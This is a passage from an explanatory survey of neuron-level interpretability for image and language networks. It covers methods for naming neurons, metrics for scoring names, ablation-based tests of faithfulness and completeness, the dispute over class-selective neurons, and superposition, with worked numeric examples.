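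The threshold partly explains why a cut-off of 0.04 looks so low next to that. If "sky" covered 5% of all pixels, an active region covering 0.5% could lie entirely within the sky and still have an IoU of only 0.1. A low score can mean that the concept is much larger than the active region, so the method somewhat favours concepts of about the region's size.

Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highlighted patches per neuron and asked whether a name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the names people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because those names can only come from the Broden collection, which has few concepts for the simple patterns these neurons respond to. One neuron that a person had described as responding to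 horizontal lines received the automatic name "crosswalk".

In their 2020 work, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with a second network that marks objects in photos. They applied it to a VGG16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Channel 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although none of the scene labels was "airplane". They then used only the channel's peak activation to pick out aeroplanes among ImageNet photos, and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. So a name can describe a channel quite well even when the overlap is low.

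The four channels whose removal did the most damage to the label "ski resort" were named snow, mountains, houses and trees. People can discuss these concepts in a way they can't discuss four index numbers. However, channels that mattered for only one label, or for none, tended to match the concepts less well than channels that mattered for many. The neurons most specific to a label may therefore be the hardest to name.

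### Combining concepts

A single word is often too narrow to describe what a neuron responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) join concepts into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Testing every formula would take too long, so at each step they extend the ten best formulas by one concept and keep the ten best again.

In the fin example, suppose "tail" covers 25 pixels that "fin" does not, and 20 of these lie in the active region. The formula "fin OR tail" then covers 75 pixels, of which 50 are in the active region. The union is 60 + 75 − 50 = 85, so the IoU rises from 0.375 to 50/85 ≈ 0.59.

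In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, network dissection labeled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Across all neurons, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some increase was guaranteed, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the short ones.

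Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% described something meaningful, while the other 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful formulas still needed interpretation. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron for vertical rails, a concept the collection had no label for. NOT was also useful, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A neuron that responds to non-blue water had one of the largest weights to "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the label to "grotto". Mu and Andreas nevertheless warn against treating a formula as causal proof, or the lack of one as proof that the network doesn't encode the concept.

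Concept induction draws names from a much larger vocabulary. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses an ontology, a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. The method collects two sets of photos, those that bring a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that leave it at 20% or less. A reasoning program then searches for a class, or a combination of classes, that includes the first set and excludes the second.

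For one neuron with a maximum of 10.90, the two limits were 8.72 and 2.18. The program returned "cross_walk", which put 99.4% of the photos on the correct side. Dalal and colleagues then searched the web for new photos of crosswalks and report that 88.7% of them activated the neuron to at least 8.72, compared with 28.9% of the photos they found by searching for other names. They confirmed a name if at least 80% of the new photos found with it activated the neuron to at least its upper limit, regardless of how many of the other photos did, and 20 names passed.

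Some neurons respond almost as often to other photos as to those matching their confirmed names. The neuron named "central_reservation" responded to 95.5% of the photos found with that term and to 85.0% of the others. The published percentages also seem to use a looser criterion than the one the paper defines. For the last 47 crosswalk photos, the paper gives a median activation of 4.13 but reports that 91.5% reached 8.72, which is impossible. The figures would make sense if the percentages counted every photo that activated the neuron at all.

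### Names from a language model

Newer methods use a model to write the description. MILAN, a captioning network, describes the 15 images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect compares the top 100 or so with a list of words, using a model trained to match images with text. For neurons in language models, researchers have shown GPT-4 the passages that activate a neuron most and asked what they have in common.

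LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, repeatedly proposes and tests names for a neuron. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet labels, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. A language model uses the scoreboard to suggest a new concept, such as "red fruit" after "strawberry" and "cherry". An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the concept's score is the neuron's mean activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the name.

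For one neuron, the scoreboard started with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the winning name for 25% of the neurons, while the rest kept an ImageNet label. LINE can miss a concept that the generator can't draw, which makes it less suitable for medical images. It may also follow only one of a polysemantic neuron's several features. Because the score is the mean activation, the loop searches for whatever activates the neuron most, as people do when they look at its top-activating photos.

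### The rest of the neuron's range

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those top photos account for. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and ran the network on the 50,000 validation photos of ImageNet. For each photo, the channel's impact is the average of two changes, one in accuracy and one in loss, each as a share of the network's total. (Loss is the penalty for giving the right label a low probability.) They then computed:

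top impact = size of the impact, summed over the top photos / size of the impact, summed over all photos

| Photos with the highest activation | Share of all photos | Top impact, all layers | Top impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

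The 15 photos that MILAN describes therefore account for about a quarter of one percent of a neuron's effect. A photo in the top 100 contributes seven or eight times as much as an ordinary one, but there are so many ordinary photos that together they account for most of the effect.

The measure covers the neuron's effect on every label. The validation set has only 50 photos per label, so the top 100 could include every photo of one label, and a name based on them might suit that label well. The sum also counts many small changes in loss that don't change any label. The table is good evidence that top photos don't describe a neuron's whole effect, but it can't show how badly they describe its effect on one label.

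Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is a linear explanation, which predicts the activation from several weighted concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the photo contains the concept, which comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the photos, not only those that activate it most, and uses a search to choose at most ten concepts. For neuron 136 of the ResNet-50, the explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A photo with a 0.9 probability of skis and a 0.1 probability of a snowmobile would get about 2.6 from these terms. Neuron 136 also responds more weakly to dogs, which methods that use only the most activating photos miss.

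On new photos, the predictions from SigLIP-based explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in that layer, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for network dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. Part of the gap comes from allowing more concepts, since the other methods gave only one description per neuron. Even the best explanations are far from complete. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07, where 1 would mean no change in the loss and 0 is the score for always using the neuron's mean.

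Middling activations can also show which concepts a network has confused. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest logit for "square" all showed large squares, with no visible preference for the left. Among six images with logits near zero, three showed other shapes on the left and two showed squares that were not on the left. If position affected the logit, one would expect such images to have middling logits, because their shape and position point to different labels.

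Six images are a small sample, but the same idea also worked on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. O'Mahony and colleagues took photos with middling logits for "blond" and clustered their penultimate-layer activations. One cluster contained photos of people with hair between brown and blond, another contained photos with problems such as poor lighting, and a third contained photos of blond people with features associated with men, such as short hair. Blond men make up 1% of the training photos. Retraining the last layer on a balanced selection from the clusters raised accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

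These experiments used the network's output neurons, whose activations are the logits and whose intended meanings are known. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden neurons to future work. A hidden neuron's middle range would probably be informative too, but the researcher would have to find the neuron's main concept before looking for the one mixed up with it.

### Scoring a name

A good score for a neuron's name should fall when the name is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six photos, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron in the example is active only on the first three, so the right name for it is "pet".

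The paper defines recall as the share of neuron-activating photos that contain the concept. "Animal" has a recall of 1, although half of the animal photos don't activate the neuron. Precision is the share of photos containing the concept that activate the neuron. "Dog" has a precision of 1, although the neuron also responds to cats. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it ranks the right name first.

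The paper turns this into two sanity checks, both starting from a concept that fits a neuron well. The missing-labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to an equal number of random inputs that lack it, which makes the concept too broad. A measure should give a noticeably lower score in both cases. The table shows how often measures did this for neurons in real image and language networks.

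| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Correlation, half of the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
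| Correlation, inputs chosen at random | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |

AUC measures how well the concept ranks active inputs above inactive ones. Inverse AUC measures how well the activation ranks inputs with the concept above those without it. The F1 score and AUPRC both combine precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and only the five at the bottom of the table clearly passed, on both real and simulated neurons.

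Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 photos out of 10,000, and the concept labels match those 10 exactly. If 10 other photos are then wrongly labeled with the concept, the labels still match the neuron's activity on 9,990 photos, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

This makes several of the results above look weaker. Asking people whether a name describes the top patches, as in *Network Dissection*, measures recall, so "animal" would pass as the name of a neuron that responds only to pets. The 80% rule of Dalal and colleagues measures precision, so "central_reservation" could pass as the name of a neuron that responds to all kinds of roads.

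On a benchmark of generated images, LINE's neuron names had an average inverse AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for DnD, which has a language model summarise descriptions of cropped images. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that both of the benchmark's measures fail a sanity check, and they also report correlation on real photos. LINE came first there too, but its average was only 0.047, against 0.041 for DnD. A software bug hurt DnD's results on two of the six networks. On the other four, the published figures average 0.056 for LINE and 0.058 for DnD, so the correlations don't show that LINE's names are better.

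Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. IoU passes, but network dissection applies it only to the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, so a name with a high IoU can still fail to describe the neuron's weaker activations. Correlation uses the whole range, and in a separate test on neurons with known meanings, it was the best of all the measures at scoring right names above wrong ones. It is therefore the most sensible default.

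### Naming a neuron for one label

Suppose a researcher selects neuron 136 for its contribution to the label "Siberian husky". The photos that activate it most show skiing and snowmobiles, so the researcher would name it "snow", and the reason for the label would look spurious. But the photos labelled "Siberian husky" may activate the neuron only moderately, in the range where it responds to dogs. The reason would then be core, and the name "snow" would describe activations that those photos rarely reach.

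The name therefore needs checking on the inputs that received the label. One can sort these inputs by the neuron's contribution, look at photos from the whole range, and measure how well each candidate name predicts the activation. If husky photos without snow activate the neuron as strongly as husky photos with snow, "snow" is the wrong name for what the neuron contributes to this label.

The husky photos alone are not enough, however. Nearly all of them contain a dog, so "snow" might get the best score because it explains small differences between the photos, even if the dog accounts for most of the activation in each. Comparing them with snowy scenes without dogs, and with dogs photographed indoors, would help separate the effect of snow from that of dogs.

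## How can one test that the network relies on a proposed reason?

Suppose a researcher has selected and named a few neurons for the label "goldfish". The researcher still has to test whether these neurons are sufficient, meaning the network would still produce the label if all the others stopped carrying information, and whether they are necessary, meaning the network would not produce the label without them. Either claim can be true without the other, and they require different experiments.

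### Faithfulness and completeness

Both experiments use ablation. To test whether the selected neurons are enough, the researcher ablates all the others. To test whether the label depends on the selected neurons, the researcher ablates only those. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the results into two numbers. In the formulas below, "score" is the quantity to explain, such as a label's logit, averaged over a set of inputs.

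faithfulness = (score with only the selected neurons − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

completeness = (score without the selected neurons − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the full network scores 10, and ablating everything leaves a score of 2. Suppose also that the network scores 8 with only the selected neurons working and 4 with only those neurons ablated.

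faithfulness = (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75

completeness = (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25

The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower value means a more complete selection. Subtracting the 2 avoids crediting the selected neurons with the part of the score that remains when no neuron carries any information, such as the constant b.

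The two numbers add up to 1 in this example, but they don't have to. Suppose A and B both output 1, and the researcher selects only A and ablates neurons by setting them to zero.

| Score | Faithfulness of the selection | Completeness of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A × B | 0 | 0 |
| the larger of A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, A is necessary for the label but not sufficient, while in the third row it is sufficient but not necessary. Either number alone would be misleading in both cases.

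Arora and colleagues applied the test to a grammar task in which the language model Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The score was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. With about 200 neurons (counted separately at each word position), both numbers were close to ideal. Testing on separate sentences makes this cleaner evidence than the recall of the one-label classifiers that Leino and colleagues cut out of VGG16.

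Faithfulness and completeness are both averages, so they can hide a rare reason. A faithfulness of 0.9 could mean that the selected neurons preserve 90% of the score on every photo, or that they preserve all of it on nine photos in ten and none on the tenth, which may be the only one with a shoal. For latent reasons, it therefore makes sense to compute both measures separately for each group of inputs.

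### What to put in a neuron's place

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. In the earlier network, the "goldfish" logit is A + 0.5B, where A is 3 on every goldfish photo and B is 1 for a shoal and 0 for a single fish. Suppose one photo in ten in the collection shows goldfish, half of those show shoals, and both neurons output zero on every other photo. Before ablation, a shoal's logit is 3.5.

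| Replacement value | Shoal's logit after replacing A | Shoal's logit after replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 3 |
| Mean over the whole collection | 0.8 | 3.03 |
| Mean over the goldfish photos | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Activation from a photo of a single goldfish | 3.5 | 3 |
| Activation from a photo of a tench | 0.5 | 3 |

The logit depends on A, but two of the replacements leave the logit at 3.5 because they give A the value it already had. Those two are suitable for finding out what distinguishes shoals from single fish, where A plays no part, but would be a poor choice for finding out what distinguishes goldfish from tench.

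Testing a neuron by setting its activation to zero can mislead if the neuron is never off on real photos. Suppose a neuron outputs between 4 and 6 on every photo, and a later neuron outputs 3 minus that activation, or zero if the result is negative. On real photos the later neuron always outputs zero. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the later one output 3, which could change any logit. That change would look like evidence that the network relies on the first neuron's information, even though it came from a state the network never reaches on a real photo. Replacing the activation with its mean, 5, avoids this because the later neuron still outputs zero.

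A neuron's mean output can also be a value it never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs 10 on one photo in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1. Setting many neurons to their separate means may also produce a combination of outputs that no photo would.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed channels from an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network by setting them either to zero or to their means. As they removed more channels, using zeros did significantly less damage than using means. One likely explanation is that ReLU channels already output zero on many inputs, so later layers often receive that value. Arora and colleagues, working with a language model, mainly used means and warned that zeros may fall outside the normal range of activations. Neither choice is safe for every network, so a result is more convincing if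 it holds for both.

A third option, called an interchange intervention, is to replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on another real input. The neuron really produces each replacement value, but that value may not fit the activations around it.

Swapping can also link a feature in the picture to a neuron in the network. Suppose that editing the water out of a duck photo lowers the label's logit from 8 to 5. The researcher then runs the edited photo again while holding the "water" neuron at its activation from the original photo. If the logit returns to 8, the water affected the label through that neuron. If it stays at 5, the water affected the label in some other way.

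### When one neuron can stand in for another

When the score is the larger of A and B and both are 5, removing either neuron leaves the score at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. Ablating neurons one at a time would miss both, as in the earlier example of a capped sum.

This happens in real networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small digit classifier that misclassified a large share of 6s when neurons 12 and 19 were both removed, but not when only one was. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together improved accuracy on one digit by more than the sum of the improvements from removing each alone.

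Training can encourage this kind of backup. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand dropout simply by copying the same information into several neurons.

Testing every pair is possible in a small layer, but a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples. Ablating the whole selection at once and measuring its completeness is more practical. If faithfulness and completeness are both close to 1, the selected neurons are enough for the label, but something outside the selection can replace them. The researcher can then keep adding neurons to the selection until completeness falls.

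A null result from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes this point about earlier work on class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to inputs with one label. Researchers had been arguing for two years about whether such neurons matter.

### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues started the dispute in 2018. They measured how strongly a neuron favours one label with an index:

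selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation on the label that activates it most, and μ₂ is its mean activation on all the other labels. A neuron with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one label scores 1, and one that responds equally to all labels scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues set neurons to zero one at a time in three networks and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage, although early layers accounted for most of this. In an ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective neurons,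 or through the images that activate a neuron most, may be misleading.

Three months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the result depended on how one measures the damage. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing one channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

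Overall accuracy barely changed because it averages over 365 equally common labels. Losing 23 points on one label lowers the average by about 0.06 points. Even if the network stopped recognising that label altogether, the average would fall by at most 0.27 points.

When Zhou and colleagues removed individual channels from the last convolutional layer, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one label by over 10 points. Some labels will always lose a few correctly classified photos by chance, and picking the worst of 365 labels makes the damage look larger. But each label had 200 test photos, so a 10-point drop means 20 photos, and the labels with the largest drops matched what the channels responded to. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

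Zhou and colleagues reproduced the finding that more selective channels matter less for overall accuracy, but they also found that removing a more selective channel did more damage to the label it affected most. When they removed channels in order, starting with the one whose removal hurt a given label most, accuracy on that label fell by about 28 points on average after five channels and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random channels made almost no difference.

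Leavitt and Morcos replied in 2020 with a different kind of experiment. Ablation can show only what happens when one removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore added a term to the loss that training minimises:

new loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

Training discourages selectivity when α is negative and encourages it when α is positive. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, while reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy near its original level. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change of only 2%. Encouraging selectivity always reduced accuracy, eventually to about 25% in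 the ResNet-18.

The network might have moved the selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum usually fell too. But it stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers, which are among the layers where researchers most often look for the reasons behind a label. Combinations of neurons there can therefore still be highly specific to a label when the neurons themselves are not.

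Bau and colleagues (2020) removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained to recognise scenes. They then measured how accurately the network could tell "ski resort" photos from other scenes. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Channels removed (of 512) | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
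| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |

If we take 50% as the score with everything ablated, the completeness of the 20 channels is 3.5/31.4, or about 0.11. In the opposite experiment, removing all but the 20 most important of the 512 channels for a label lowered accuracy on that label by an average of only 3.6%. Accuracy at recognising all 365 labels, however, fell to 2.1%. So about 20 channels of this layer were necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a typical label. The test also counts false alarms, unlike the recall of Leino and colleagues' one-label classifiers.

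Most of these findings are compatible. Removing a selective neuron usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but it can severely reduce accuracy on one label. A network can learn to classify well with far less selectivity, but this doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons.

The broader conclusions are harder to reconcile. Morcos and colleagues' warning against studying selective neurons goes further than their data support, at least when the goal is to explain a single label. The damage that Zhou and colleagues found doesn't show that selective neurons are the best ones to study either. Selectivity measures how much a neuron's response differs between labels, but latent reasons divide the inputs within a label. A neuron that responds to shoals of every species would have low selectivity and could still separate two kinds of goldfish photo. Morcos and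 colleagues say they didn't measure selectivity for features.

Averaging over all of a label's photos can also hide the effect of a reason that applies to only a few of them. If one goldfish photo in ten shows a shoal, removing the neuron that recognises shoals can lower the label's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every shoal photo. ImageNet has 50 validation photos per label, so the measured effect would depend on about five photos. Testing a rare reason requires collecting more examples of it.

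### Testing a neuron's description

Ablation can show that a neuron matters even when the neuron's description is wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) also tested the descriptions. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and had scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues selected 300 neurons whose descriptions scored in the top 0.6%.

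They first checked the descriptions without intervening. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of those that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The original score did not predict which descriptions would do well. It relied on ten text samples, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "2000 and 2001", five random samples will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed.

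Huang and colleagues then replaced neurons' activations with those from a different prompt. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran tests of this kind on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, swapping the activations of whole groups of neurons with suitable descriptions.

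On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Number neurons did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The network therefore used some neurons in that layer for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so some accurate descriptions may have failed because the information was spread over many neurons.

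This was an early test of one description method on one old model. Arora and colleagues had more success in 2026 with newer descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of their questions was "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons with a large effect on the output, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

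The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all except the one for the word "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

They also found a single neuron with a clear effect, whose description was the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. Scaling its activation by factors between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL.

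The two results are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues started from descriptions and checked whether the neurons had the expected effect, whereas Arora and colleagues took neurons that already had an effect and kept those whose descriptions made sense. The experiment by Arora and colleagues shows that some descriptions correctly predict how a neuron affects an answer, but it doesn't show how often a randomly chosen description would. It supports selecting neurons by their effect and then naming them.

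### What a logical guarantee would add

All of these tests use a finite set of inputs, so a network could still behave differently on an input outside that set. A logical explanation of a label is a set of conditions on the input such that every input meeting them provably gets the label. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses internal neurons to make such proofs faster.

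One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers between 0 and 4 and has two hidden ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The score for label 1 is h₁ − 4h₂, and the score for label 2 is the negative of that. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5 and the network outputs label 1.

Now require both neurons to stay in the same state as on this input, with the first one on and the second one off:

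2x₁ + x₃ > 0

−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 0

When both conditions hold, the score for label 1 is 2x₁ + x₃, which is positive, and the score for label 2 is negative, so the network gives every such input label 1. This proves the label for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

Each hidden neuron can be on or off, so 50 neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states. Fixing neurons reduces this number but may make the conditions too narrow. To decide which neurons to leave free, Kolárik and colleagues alter the input slightly until the label changes. They leave free the neurons that switch on or off between the original input and the altered one, and fix the rest.

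In the small example, the second input can be (1, 4, 0), where h₁ is 2, h₂ is 3, and the network outputs label 2. The first neuron is on for both inputs, but the second switches from off to on, so only the second is relevant. If the second neuron is left free, the explanation can cover inputs such as (3, 4, 0), where h₂ is on but the label is still 1.

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together, then proves that the original input can't get any other label. A second procedure uses that proof to find looser conditions that still rule out other labels. Kolárik and colleagues prove that the final conditions are correct for the original network no matter which neurons they fixed, though a poor choice can make the search slow or the conditions narrow.

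Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks with up to 14 layers and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, or at most 700 hidden neurons. The data were handwritten digits, small photos, traffic signs and two medical datasets, with 100 starting inputs from each. Each explanation had a time limit of between 5 and 15 minutes. On heart-attack data, the earlier method that used no information about neurons never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing all but the relevant neurons was usually the fastest or second-fastest option. In further tests with 200 neurons per layer, only some methods finished at every depth. The theory also covers convolutional networks, the kind used in most of the image experiments, but the researchers leave testing them to future work.

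The guarantee covers inputs that meet the conditions, but it doesn't establish that the relevant neurons are the reason for the label. A neuron that drops from 10 to 0.1 when the label changes never switches off, so the method doesn't count it as relevant, even if that drop caused the change. Other inputs may get the same label without meeting the conditions, so the proof shows that the conditions are sufficient for the label but not that they are necessary.

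Each explanation also starts from a single input. For a goldfish photo, the conditions would apply to thousands of pixel values and would probably cover altered versions of that photo but few other photos of goldfish. The formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, so people need additional software to interpret them.

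## Are single neurons the right units?

Some neurons are hard to name because they are polysemantic, which means they have no single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A layer has to represent three features with two neurons, which can output negative numbers. Each feature has its own pair of activations, and the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart. With invented names for the features, the layer looks like this:

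| Feature in the photo | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| fin | 1 | 0 |
| bowl | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| plant | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a photo shows several features, their activations add up. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the feature's own number in the table, adds the products, and turns a negative result into zero:

bowl reading = ReLU(−0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2)

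For a photo with only a bowl, the bowl reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The fin and plant readings are both −0.5, which the ReLU changes to 0, so the layer has stored three features in two neurons without error. A photo with a fin and a bowl gives a reading of 0.5 for each instead of 1. A photo with all three gives activations of 0 and 0, the same as a photo with none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

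Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, but the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

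### What happens to a list of selected neurons

Suppose the "goldfish" logit is the sum of the fin and bowl readings. Half of the goldfish photos show only a fin, and the other half show only a bowl, with the fish hardly visible. Every photo then has a logit of 1, and the label has two equally common latent reasons. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient gives these scores.

| Photos | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
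|---|---|---|
| with a fin | 1 | 0 |
| with a bowl | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| all goldfish photos | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The fin, a core feature, accounts for 50% of the average logit. Neuron 1, which comes first, accounts for 62.5% because a quarter of the bowl's effect also passes through it. The photos that activate neuron 1 most all show fins, so people would name it "fin" and attribute the full 62.5% to the core feature.

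Ablation doesn't fix this. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the fin photos' logit to 0, but it also lowers the bowl photos' logit from 1 to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero lowers the bowl photos' logit to 0.25 and raises their plant reading from 0 to 0.25, although the bowl photos show no plants.

Grouping the photos by both activations still works, because (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are far apart. But a bowl and a plant look the same on neuron 1 alone, so keeping only that neuron would make them impossible to separate.

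An obvious theme in the examples that most activate a neuron is little evidence that the network uses that neuron as a unit. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated single neurons of BERT, an older language model. They found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

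### Directions for named concepts

One alternative is to use a combination of neurons as the unit. The simplest way to find a direction for "bowl" is to average the activations over photos with bowls and subtract the average over photos without them. In the two-neuron layer, with equal numbers of each kind of photo, the result is (−0.75, 1.3), which points the same way as the bowl's activations, (−0.5, 0.87). Another way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and use its weights as the direction.

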